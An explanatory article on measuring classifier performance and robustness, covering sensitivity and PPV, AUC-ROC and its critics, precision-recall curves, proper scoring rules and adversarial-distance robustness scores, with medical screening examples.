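# Measuring the performance and robustness of classifiers: AUC-ROC, distance-based robustness scores and the limits of a single number

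## Scores, thresholds and the two meanings of a good classifier

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. In medicine the cases are mostly patients or their scans, and there are mostly two categories: positive cases, which have the disease in question, and negative cases, which do not. Classifiers range from formulas short enough to work through on paper to neural networks that process a whole mammogram. Most first output a score rather than a yes or no, and someone then has to decide what happens to a patient who scores 0.3. The score is often an estimated probability of disease, but it need not be, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. It only has to be higher for cases that look more positive.

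The usual way to turn a score into an action is to set a decision threshold, so that the clinic treats everyone at or above a certain score as positive. The action that follows a positive result varies a lot. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In half of the trial, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other half, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images, and the software also marked suspicious spots (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The AI-supported half caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard half, and both halves correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Those are results for radiologists and software together.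 If the clinics had sent every high scorer straight to a biopsy, the same scores would have led to a very different outcome.

Choosing the threshold is a medical question, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue against leaving it to a statistical formula. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. A surgeon who uses it accepts up to nine needlessly extensive operations on benign tumours for every operation on a malignant one. In general, a threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives per true positive. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for ADNEX at 5% to 40%, which means accepting at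 most 19 false positives per true positive at the low end and 1.5 at the high end.

### One table of 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them have the disease. The prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease, is 10%. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
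| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged: 810/900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 80/170, or 47%.
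- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are negative: 810/830, or 97.6%.

Sensitivity and specificity use the columns of the table, PPV and NPV use the rows, and people often confuse the two pairs. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish the pairs by time. Sensitivity and specificity work backward from the true outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the test, while PPV and NPV work forward from the result, which the doctor already has. A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know the PPV.

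Accuracy, the measure many people would use first, is the share of all patients whom the classifier gets right. Here it is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%, which is lower than the 90% a classifier would get by flagging nobody.

Now move the same classifier to a population where only 1% have the disease, and hold its sensitivity and specificity fixed. Of 1,000 people 10 are ill, and the classifier flags 8 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy people, which makes 99. The PPV is 8/107, or 7.5%, down from 47%, although nothing about the classifier has changed. With p for the prevalence, the general formula is

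PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

and as p shrinks, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator swamp the rest.

Breast screening looks a lot like the 1% case. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran a commercial AI model called Transpara over 117,709 past screening exams from Norway. The exams included 937 with cancer (0.8%): radiologists had found 737 of these at screening, and the other 200 came to light within the following two years. The model scores each exam from 1 to 10. For its newer version, their counts give these rates at two possible thresholds:

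| Scores flagged | Exams flagged | Cancers among them | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 only | 12,605 | 778 | 83.0% | 89.9% | 6.2% |
| 8 to 10 | 37,226 | 860 | 91.8% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 picks up 82 more cancers and flags 24,621 more exams, about 300 for each extra cancer. That might be worthwhile if a second radiologist reviews each flagged exam, but it almost certainly isn't if each flagged woman is called back to hospital.

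Practitioners who routinely order tests misjudge this arithmetic badly. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, mostly physicians. One question described a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and asked for the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. The median answer was 95%. The right answer is 2%, since testing 1,000 people yields one true positive and about fifty false ones. Because 95% is also the test's specificity, many respondents may have confused the specificity with the probability they were asked for.

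The recalculation at 1% assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, treats them as stable for practical purposes but grants that they can vary. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think this variation matters more than most users of tests realise. Disease usually comes in degrees, and tests err most on people near the borderline, so the rates depend on how many borderline people there are. In their hypothetical example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on clear-cut hospital cases and unrelated controls, and find that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a family doctor whose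 patients have a 10% prevalence, the first pair of figures implies a PPV of 78% and the second implies 50%.

This could raise the PPV in the 1% calculation, but the great majority of flagged people would still be healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. At the top of that range, going from 10% prevalence to 1% would raise the specificity in the worked example from 90% to about 94.5%, and the PPV from 7.5% to about 13%.

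### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease or go on to develop it.

A model can rank patients well and still estimate their risk badly. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had compared on two million British patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, respectively, so they rank people about equally well. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half.) But QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. With the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2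 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Anyone who chose between them on AUC alone would pick Framingham because its AUC is 0.005 higher, and would select nearly twice as many men for treatment.

### Performance and robustness

These rates and calibration all describe performance, which is how often the model is right on data like its test data. Robustness, by contrast, is whether the model stays right when the input or the population changes.

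Accuracy on clean images and robustness to altered ones can conflict, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). They trained one neural network on small retinal scans in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training, which penalizes a network for changing its output when the image changes slightly. They then measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the categories. On clean test images, the ordinary network scored 82.9% and the adversarially trained one 72.6%. On images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage, the ordinary network scored 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the dataset's four categories, while the adversarially trained one scored 60.9%. Under deliberate attacks, the ordinary networks fell to practically zero on all five medical datasets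 in the study, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the damage was artificial. On one of the five datasets, chest X-rays for pneumonia, adversarial training gave no advantage on the damaged images. Still, a hospital that compared the two retinal networks only on clean test data would have chosen the one that is barely better than guessing on damaged scans.

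*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives a common definition of robustness as the ability to keep decisions consistent under small changes to the input. A classifier that flags nobody is perfectly robust by this definition, because no change to the input alters its answer. A robustness score therefore means little to someone who does not also know how often the classifier is right.

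It also means little unless we know which changes the score covers. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask for two specifications, which aspect of performance has to hold steady ("robustness of what") and against which disturbances ("robustness to what"). In an example they borrow, an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may have no reason to worry about attackers, but the maker of a self-driving car does.

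Three sorts of change matter most here, and *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) collects clinical examples of each. The first is accidental noise, which gets into the input while someone is acquiring or processing it. Examples include a blurred image, a shift in brightness, heavy JPEG compression and an outlier in a gene expression measurement. This noise has no particular tendency to fall where the model is weak.

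An attacker searches all changes up to some size for the one that does the most damage to the classifier's answer. Researchers have built such attacks on cancer images, heart traces and the wording of clinical notes. Because the attacker picks the worst case, an attack does at least as much damage as any accidental change within the same limit, though it is usually much less likely to occur.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. The scanner may be a different make, the radiation dose lower, or the patients older or sicker. Tamponi and colleagues follow a common convention in grouping accidental noise and distribution shift under "natural" robustness. It helps to separate them, because a shift can change the mix of patients without degrading any single image. The move from 10% to 1% prevalence in the worked example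 was a shift of this kind, and it cut the PPV by a factor of six.

### How big is a change?

To call a change "small", we need a way to measure it. A norm expresses the size of a change as a single number. Suppose a model uses only two lab values for a patient, both on the same scale. One change raises the first value by 3 and lowers the second by 4, while another raises the first by 5 and leaves the second alone. The L1 norm adds up the amounts, ignoring signs, which gives 7 for the first change and 5 for the second. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is 5 for both. The L-infinity norm is the largest single amount, ignoring signs, which is 4 for the first change and 5 for the second.

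| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (+5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under L1 the first change is the bigger one. Under L-infinity it is the second, and under L2 they tie.

L-infinity and L1 can disagree widely on images, which are longer lists of numbers. Mouton and colleagues limited their attacks to an L-infinity size of 4/255, so no pixel could change by more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, brightening all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 greyscale image by that amount has size 0.016 under L-infinity and 16 under L1. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 under both, which makes it about 64 times larger than the brightening under L-infinity but 16 times smaller under L1. Lab values add another problem because a temperature and a sodium level have different units, so whoever computes the norm must first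 decide how many degrees count as much as one millimole.

For a given norm, the adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's answer. Several robustness scores build on this distance. To interpret a distance of 5, a reader also needs to know which norm was used, whether changes of that sort ever happen in a clinic, and whether the original answer was correct.

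Larsen and colleagues also sum up the newer mammography model's performance in one figure, an AUC of 0.928. Given a random exam with cancer and a random exam without, the model ranks the one with cancer higher about 93 times in 100. A reader couldn't work out from the AUC that 94% of the exams with the top score had no cancer. Nor could they tell how the model would do on other equipment, because every image in the study came from the same type of Siemens machine.

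## What AUC-ROC measures, and what it ignores by construction

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, trace to the Second World War, when engineers used the method to analyse radar receivers. Psychologists later drew the same curves for people trying to detect faint lights and sounds, and radiologists, who also look for faint signals, then adopted them. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a guide to the area under the curve in the journal *Radiology*. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, estimate that by about 2011 more than 6,000 papers a year were using the area to measure performance.

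### Building the curve

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three patients who have a disease, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four who don't. We start with a threshold above 0.9, which flags nobody, and lower it past one patient's score at a time. At each threshold, we record the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the disease who are flagged, or 1 minus the specificity.

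| Threshold | Newly flagged patient | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.9 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | ill | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | healthy | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | ill | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | ill | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | healthy | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | healthy | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | healthy | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Each ill patient moves the curve up by a third, and each healthy patient moves it right by a quarter. If every ill patient scored higher than every healthy one, the curve would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. Scores unrelated to the disease give, on average, a diagonal line and an area of 0.5.

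The area here consists of four columns, one for each healthy patient. Each column is 1/4 wide and as high as the sensitivity at that point. The column for the healthy patient at 0.8 is 1/3 high, because only one of the three ill patients scores higher. The other three columns are 1 high. The area is therefore 1/4 × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/12, or about 0.83.

Each column's height is the share of ill patients who outscore that healthy patient, so the area under the curve is the share of ill-healthy pairs that the model ranks correctly. Counting pairs directly gives the same answer. The ill patient at 0.9 outscores all four healthy patients, and the ill patients at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each, so the model ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly.

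This count is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which can be calculated from ranks. If the seven patients are ranked from 1 for the lowest score to 7 for the highest, the ill patients have ranks 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 16. Subtracting 6, the smallest total that three patients can have (1 + 2 + 3), gives U = 10. AUC is U divided by the number of ill-healthy pairs. Using ranks avoids comparing every pair, which matters for big datasets. The Norwegian mammography exams, for instance, form about 109 million such pairs.

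A tied pair counts as half. If the healthy patient who scored 0.8 had instead tied with an ill patient at 0.7, the threshold would have reached both at once, the curve would have moved diagonally, and the AUC would have been 10.5/12.

An AUC from seven patients is obviously shaky. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary from one sample of patients to the next. With A for the AUC, m for the number of positive cases and n for the number of negative ones, it is

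SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximated these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For the seven patients, the standard error is 0.175, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.49 to 1.18, even though AUC cannot exceed 1. For the mammography model, with 937 cancers, 116,772 other exams and an AUC of 0.928, the standard error is 0.006. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of cancers. With 100 cancers and the same 116,772 other exams, the standard error would be about 0.018, and adding more exams without cancer would hardly reduce it.

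### What drops out of the calculation

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven scores by 100 gives values from 0.009 down to 0.001, in the same order and with the same AUC of 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues make this point with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. After such a division, a surgeon following the model would not offer advanced surgery even to a woman at extremely high risk of cancer, yet the AUC would be unchanged. Any other change that keeps the order also leaves the AUC the same, so AUC carries no information about calibration.

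Prevalence drops out too. Make 100 copies of each healthy patient, so that there are 3 ill patients and 400 healthy ones. The model now ranks 1,000 of 1,200 pairs correctly, which is still 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5 it used to flag two ill patients and one healthy one, for a PPV of 67%, and it now flags two ill patients and 100 healthy ones, for a PPV of 2%. (As with sensitivity and specificity, a different mix of mild and severe cases can still change the AUC.)

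AUC doesn't depend on a choice of decision threshold either. It can be read as the average sensitivity over all specificities, weighted equally. These include specificities of 10% or 20%, at which a clinic would flag most of its healthy patients.

AUC-ROC also ignores how serious each kind of error is, which can matter a lot when two models' ROC curves cross. Suppose models A and B each sort patients into two groups, high and low. Model A puts 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in the high group, while model B puts 90% and 40% there. Patients in the same group are tied, so each curve consists of two straight lines.

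```
sensitivity
100% |                                        *
 90% |                B              A
 80% |              B       A
 70% |            BA
 60% |    A      B
 50% |   A     B
 40% |   A   B
 30% |  A  B
 20% | A  B
 10% | AB
  0% |*
     +-----------------------------------------
      0%                 50%                100%
                 false positive rate
```

Both models have an AUC of 0.75. If each screens 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, model A misses 40 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms, while model B misses 10 and raises 360. If a missed case is 3 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors do as much harm as 210 false alarms and B's as much as 390. If a missed case is 19 times as bad, the totals are 850 for A and 550 for B. The totals are equal when a missed case is 9 times as bad, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 10%. A clinic that knows roughly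 how bad each kind of error is can easily choose between the models, but it can't choose by AUC because the two AUCs are equal.

### The dispute over hidden costs

Statisticians have long known that AUC is unreliable for comparing classifiers whose ROC curves cross. Hand (2009) goes further in *Measuring classifier performance*, arguing that comparing two models by AUC amounts to judging each under a different assumption about how bad the errors are.

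If a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to flag everyone whose true risk is at least 1/(1 + k). When a model is evaluated, k is often unknown, so it is reasonable to calculate the lowest achievable loss for each plausible k and take a weighted average. Hand proves that one particular set of weights makes this average a linear function of AUC. These weights are generated by picking a patient at random, looking up the true risk at that patient's score, and taking the k for which this risk is the best threshold. If the losses from a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, and p is the prevalence, the average lowest loss is then 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

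These weights depend on how the model spreads patients over the risk scale. At 10% prevalence, model A puts 150 of 1,000 patients in a group with a 40% risk and 850 in a group with a 4.7% risk. Its AUC corresponds to a 15% chance that k is 1.5 and an 85% chance that k is about 20. Model B has 450 patients at 20% risk and 550 at 1.8%, so its AUC corresponds to a 45% chance that k is 4 and a 55% chance that k is 54. Both averages come to 0.045, which is why the AUCs are tied. But how bad it is to miss a tumour depends on the tumour and the treatment, not on which software the hospital uses. In one of Hand's examples, two models both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied probability that the two errors are equally bad is about 0.7 for one model and zero for the other.

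Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. Let c = k/(1 + k), which is 1/2 when the two errors are equally bad. The default weight on each c is 6c(1 − c), a curve known as the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. If L is the average lowest cost under these weights, and Lmax is the same average for a model whose scores carry no information, then

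H = 1 − L/Lmax

so that a useless model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Unlike AUC, H varies with prevalence.

H and AUC can rank models differently. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers to predict which would be good or bad. One had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The other had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Both models were poor and the gap in H was tiny, so the example gives little evidence of how often such reversals matter.

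The default weights can also favour the wrong model. At 10% prevalence, H is 0.14 for model A and 0.05 for model B, because weights centred on equally bad errors favour the model with fewer false alarms. A clinic that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose B. Hand concedes that the default is partly arbitrary. He advises researchers who know more about how bad each error is to use their own weights and also report H with the default weights. In the manual for their H-measure software, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a later default that they designed for datasets in which one category is much rarer than the other.

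Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that users always choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. They reject this assumption because users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold for one set of patients may not be the best for the next. Instead, they set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen patient and draw c uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the threshold. The expected cost is then again a linear function of AUC, and the weights on the costs are the same for every model.

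For the seven patients, for example, the threshold can go above all the scores, in any gap between them or below them all. The mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) over these eight positions is 65%. For large samples the mean is 1/4 + AUC/2, so even a model that ranks everyone perfectly averages only 75%, because most randomly placed thresholds are bad.

Both derivations are correct, but they apply to different users. Hand's user knows the costs by the time the model goes into use and always finds the best threshold, while the user in the reply sets a threshold unrelated to the costs. A hospital that has settled on 10% after weighing missed cancers against needless operations is closer to Hand's user, though it may miss the best threshold if its model is badly calibrated. It also doesn't need to average over costs, since it can compare models at the threshold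 it uses. Flach and colleagues add that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its Beta weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

In their 2013 paper, Hand and Anagnostopoulos restate the objection without mentioning costs. They argue that the chance of a hospital choosing 90% risk as its threshold for flagging patients can't depend on which type of model estimated the risk. But they accept that AUC is coherent when the hospital will follow up a fixed share of patients, such as the 5% it can afford, whatever their risks. Even then, AUC gives equal weight to every share from 0% to 100%, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

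The argument is about whether AUC can measure the quality of the decisions made using the classifier. It doesn't affect the pair-ranking interpretation, which Flach and colleagues call undoubtedly independent of the model.

### Rare diseases and the precision-recall curve

Another common complaint is that AUC makes models for rare diseases look better than they are, as with the mammography model, which has a high AUC but a low PPV. Critics often recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") as the threshold moves. The area under it, often called AUPRC, is usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the PPVs calculated at each ill patient going down the ranking.

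For the seven patients, setting the threshold at the score of each ill patient in turn gives PPVs of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. With 100 copies of each healthy patient, the PPVs become 1/1, 2/102 and 3/103, and their average drops to 0.35, while AUC stays at 0.83. A model with no predictive ability gets an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its area under the precision-recall curve equals the prevalence.

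*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against the idea that the precision-recall area is the better measure simply because positive cases are rare. It first expresses both areas in terms of the false positive rates at thresholds set to each positive case's score. AUC is 1 minus the average of these rates. The precision-recall area is also 1 minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all patients flagged at its threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negative cases before it is subtracted. Few patients score above a high threshold, so the division gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

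Suppose a model ranks seven patients from most to least likely to be ill, and their true conditions, in that order, are healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, ill. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two corrects one pair and raises AUC by 1/12. But swapping the top two raises average precision by 0.17, while swapping the bottom two raises it by only 0.02. McDermott and colleagues prove in general that correcting any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order adds the same amount to AUC, but adds more to the area under the precision-recall curve the higher up the pair is.

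This can disadvantage whole groups of patients. If the disease is much rarer in one group than in another, and the model is well calibrated for the low-prevalence group, few patients in that group have high scores. Few of the corrections that most increase the precision-recall area therefore involve them. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as prevalence in that group approaches zero, the most valuable correction almost certainly involves only patients in the other group. The proof requires perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

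They also tested the effect in simulations, with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUC, the AUC of both groups rose together. Choosing by precision-recall area instead favoured the high-prevalence group, and in the more realistic of two versions of the simulation, the other group's AUC fell. On four real datasets, split by sex and by race, the effect was weak and inconsistent where the groups had similar prevalence. The bias towards the high-prevalence group grew with the gap in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation is based on only eight comparisons.

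McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended the area under the precision-recall curve because positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Their own advice depends on what the model is for. When a laboratory is picking a few molecules for expensive tests, only the top of the ranking matters, and they recommend the area under the precision-recall curve. For early cancer screening they recommend AUC, because missed cancers do serious harm and are ranked low. That assumes the clinic can use a low threshold. A screening programme that can call back only 3% of women will act only on the top of the ranking, so improvements further down won't help any of its patients, even though they count fully towards AUC.

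AUC measures how well a model separates people with a disease from people without it. Van Calster and colleagues, writing for the international statistical guidance initiative STRATOS, see no grounds for calling it misleading. In their view, a rare disease doesn't make the measurement wrong, because rarity is a property of the population, just as the harm of an error is a property of the medical decision. They object to the precision-recall area because it leaves out true negatives (healthy people whom the model correctly leaves alone), varies with prevalence and has no clear interpretation. But they agree that AUC is incomplete, and say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

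This seems right about what AUC measures, but the critics have a point about how people read it. The mammography model's AUC of 0.928 is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that most flagged women have cancer. Reporting the PPV at the threshold in use would correct that mistake directly, unlike the precision-recall area, which also averages over thresholds that nobody will use.

### Counting only part of the curve

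Partial AUC is meant to leave out irrelevant thresholds by measuring only the part of the curve where the specificity, or the sensitivity, is acceptable. It separates models A and B, which have the same AUC, but the better model depends on the range chosen. For false positive rates up to 20%, the average sensitivity is 46% for A and 23% for B. For sensitivities of 80% or more, the average specificity is 23% for A and 46% for B.

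The cut-off is hard to justify because it implies a trade-off between missed cases and false positives without weighing the harms of each. Van Calster and colleagues point out that requiring at least 90% sensitivity, which sounds sensible for cancer, can imply very different decision thresholds depending on the specificity and the prevalence. At 90% sensitivity, model B produces 4 false positives per true positive when the prevalence is 10%, and 44 when it is 1%. A surgeon who accepts at most nine false positives per true positive would use the model in the first population but not in the second, although the sensitivity is the same in both.

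### Proper, semi-proper and improper measures

Van Calster and colleagues also check, for each measure, whether a wrong model can score better than the right one, which gives every patient the correct probability of disease. A measure is improper if a wrong model can score better on average, and proper if none can. A proper measure is strictly proper if every wrong model scores worse, and semi-proper if some can tie.

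They illustrate this with 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each, using a prevalence of about 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. They compare the correct model with ten distorted versions. One distortion cuts every probability below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushes every probability above 50% close to 1.

| Measure | Correct model | Distorted model | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
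| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.232 | strictly proper |
| AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 | semi-proper |
| Accuracy at the 10% threshold | 40.8% | 73.7% | improper |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The distorted model's score is worse than the roughly 0.21 it would get by assigning every patient the average risk. Its AUC is still the same as the correct model's, because the distortion doesn't change how patients are ranked. AUC fell only for the two versions that changed the ranking, to 0.737 in the one with random shifts to the probabilities and to 0.733 in the one with the wrong weight on one of the four predictors.

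The distorted model has much higher accuracy than the correct one. At a 10% threshold, the correct model flags most patients and is often wrong. The distorted model flags only patients whose true risk is at least 50%, so it is right more often but misses many more of the ill. Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are also improper when each is used alone at a fixed threshold. For example, flagging everyone gives perfect sensitivity.

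The precision-recall area and partial AUC are semi-proper, like AUC, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against both because they mix ranking with an unstated judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, only F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity at one threshold, was both improper and mixed in this way. They recommend AUC, but only alongside a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease, and a measure such as net benefit that accounts for the harm errors do.

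## How distance to a changed answer becomes a robustness score

AUC, calibration and net benefit all take each patient's data as given. Robustness scores measure what happens when the data change, and many of them start from the adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. If f(x) is the answer for input x, and r is a change to x, then

adversarial distance at x = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

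where ‖r‖ is the size of r under some chosen norm. The inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another form its decision boundary, so the adversarial distance is how far x lies from that boundary. It concerns one patient's input, and measuring how far a whole population has moved takes different tools.

### A classifier simple enough to solve

Suppose a classifier takes two lab values, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and classifies a patient as positive if the score is 0 or more. A patient with values (3, 2) scores 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. The answer changes only if the score falls by slightly more than 12, which the figures below round to 12.

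The size of the change needed depends on the norm. Under L2, lowering the two values in the ratio 3 to 4 reduces the score fastest, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. Under L-infinity, both values can move by the full distance at once, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. Under L1, the distance is the sum of the two changes, so it is best to lower only the value with the larger weight, which reduces the score by 4 per unit.

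| Norm | Fall in score per unit | Adversarial distance | Smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | (−1.44, −1.92) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (−1.71, −1.71) |
| L1 | 4 | 12/4 = 3 | (0, −3) |

Another classifier ignores the second value and computes 5x₁ − 3. It also gives this patient a score of 12, so the distance to a changed answer is 12/5 = 2.4 under all three norms. The two classifiers are equally robust for this patient under L2, but the original is less robust under L-infinity and more robust under L1.

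Units matter as much as the norm. Suppose the second value is a concentration, and the laboratory switches from grams per decilitre to grams per litre. The patient's 2 becomes 20 and the weight of 4 becomes 0.4, so every patient gets the same score and the same answer. But the L2 distance rises from 2.4 to 12/√(3² + 0.4²) = 3.96. The distance for the classifier that ignores this value stays at 2.4, so two classifiers that had equal distances now differ by 65% only because the units changed. Dividing each value by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary units, but the distances then depend on which patients were used to calculate the standard deviations.

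### Upper bounds from attacks

A neural network's boundary is curved and its input may have many thousands of values, so there is no such formula. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the exact minimum for a deep network as infeasible. Researchers instead try to find upper and lower bounds on the distance.

Any successful attack gives an upper bound. If a change of size 3 alters the answer, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack that looks for small changes by repeatedly treating the network as if it were linear:

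1. At the current point, compute the score and its gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises with each input value.
2. Pretend that the score is linear with those slopes, and step to where it would reach zero. Under L2, the step's length is the score divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Repeat from the new point until the network's answer changes or the point is practically on the boundary.
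4. Add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, to make sure that it ends on the other side.

Suppose the score is x₁² + x₂² − 25, so the boundary is a circle of radius 5. A patient at (6, 8) is 10 from the centre, so the true distance to the boundary is 5. The score there is 75 and the gradient has length 20, so the first step is 75/20 = 3.75 long. The next two steps are 1.125 and 0.123, which brings the total to 4.998. Adding 2% gives 5.10, slightly more than the true distance.

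With more than two categories, DeepFool makes this calculation for each rival category and steps towards the one that looks nearest. It usually needed fewer than three rounds on the networks in the paper. But the method is greedy and can miss the nearest point on the boundary, because the slopes at the starting point may lead it to a more distant part.

The bound can be much looser with one attack than with another. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, DeepFool needed to change an image by an average of 0.19% of its size. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single step, needed 4.7%. The older attack alone would have made the network seem about 25 times as robust.

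A capable attack also gives a loose bound if it always changes the input by the maximum amount allowed. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) recommend taking small steps, checking the answer after each one and stopping as soon as it changes. They then run another attack and keep the smaller of the two distances.

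An image usually has other boundary points in different directions that are almost as close as the nearest one. Paiton and colleagues found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. They then searched for the next nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. In many of these directions, the boundary was only slightly farther away. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. The type of training affected the distances much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

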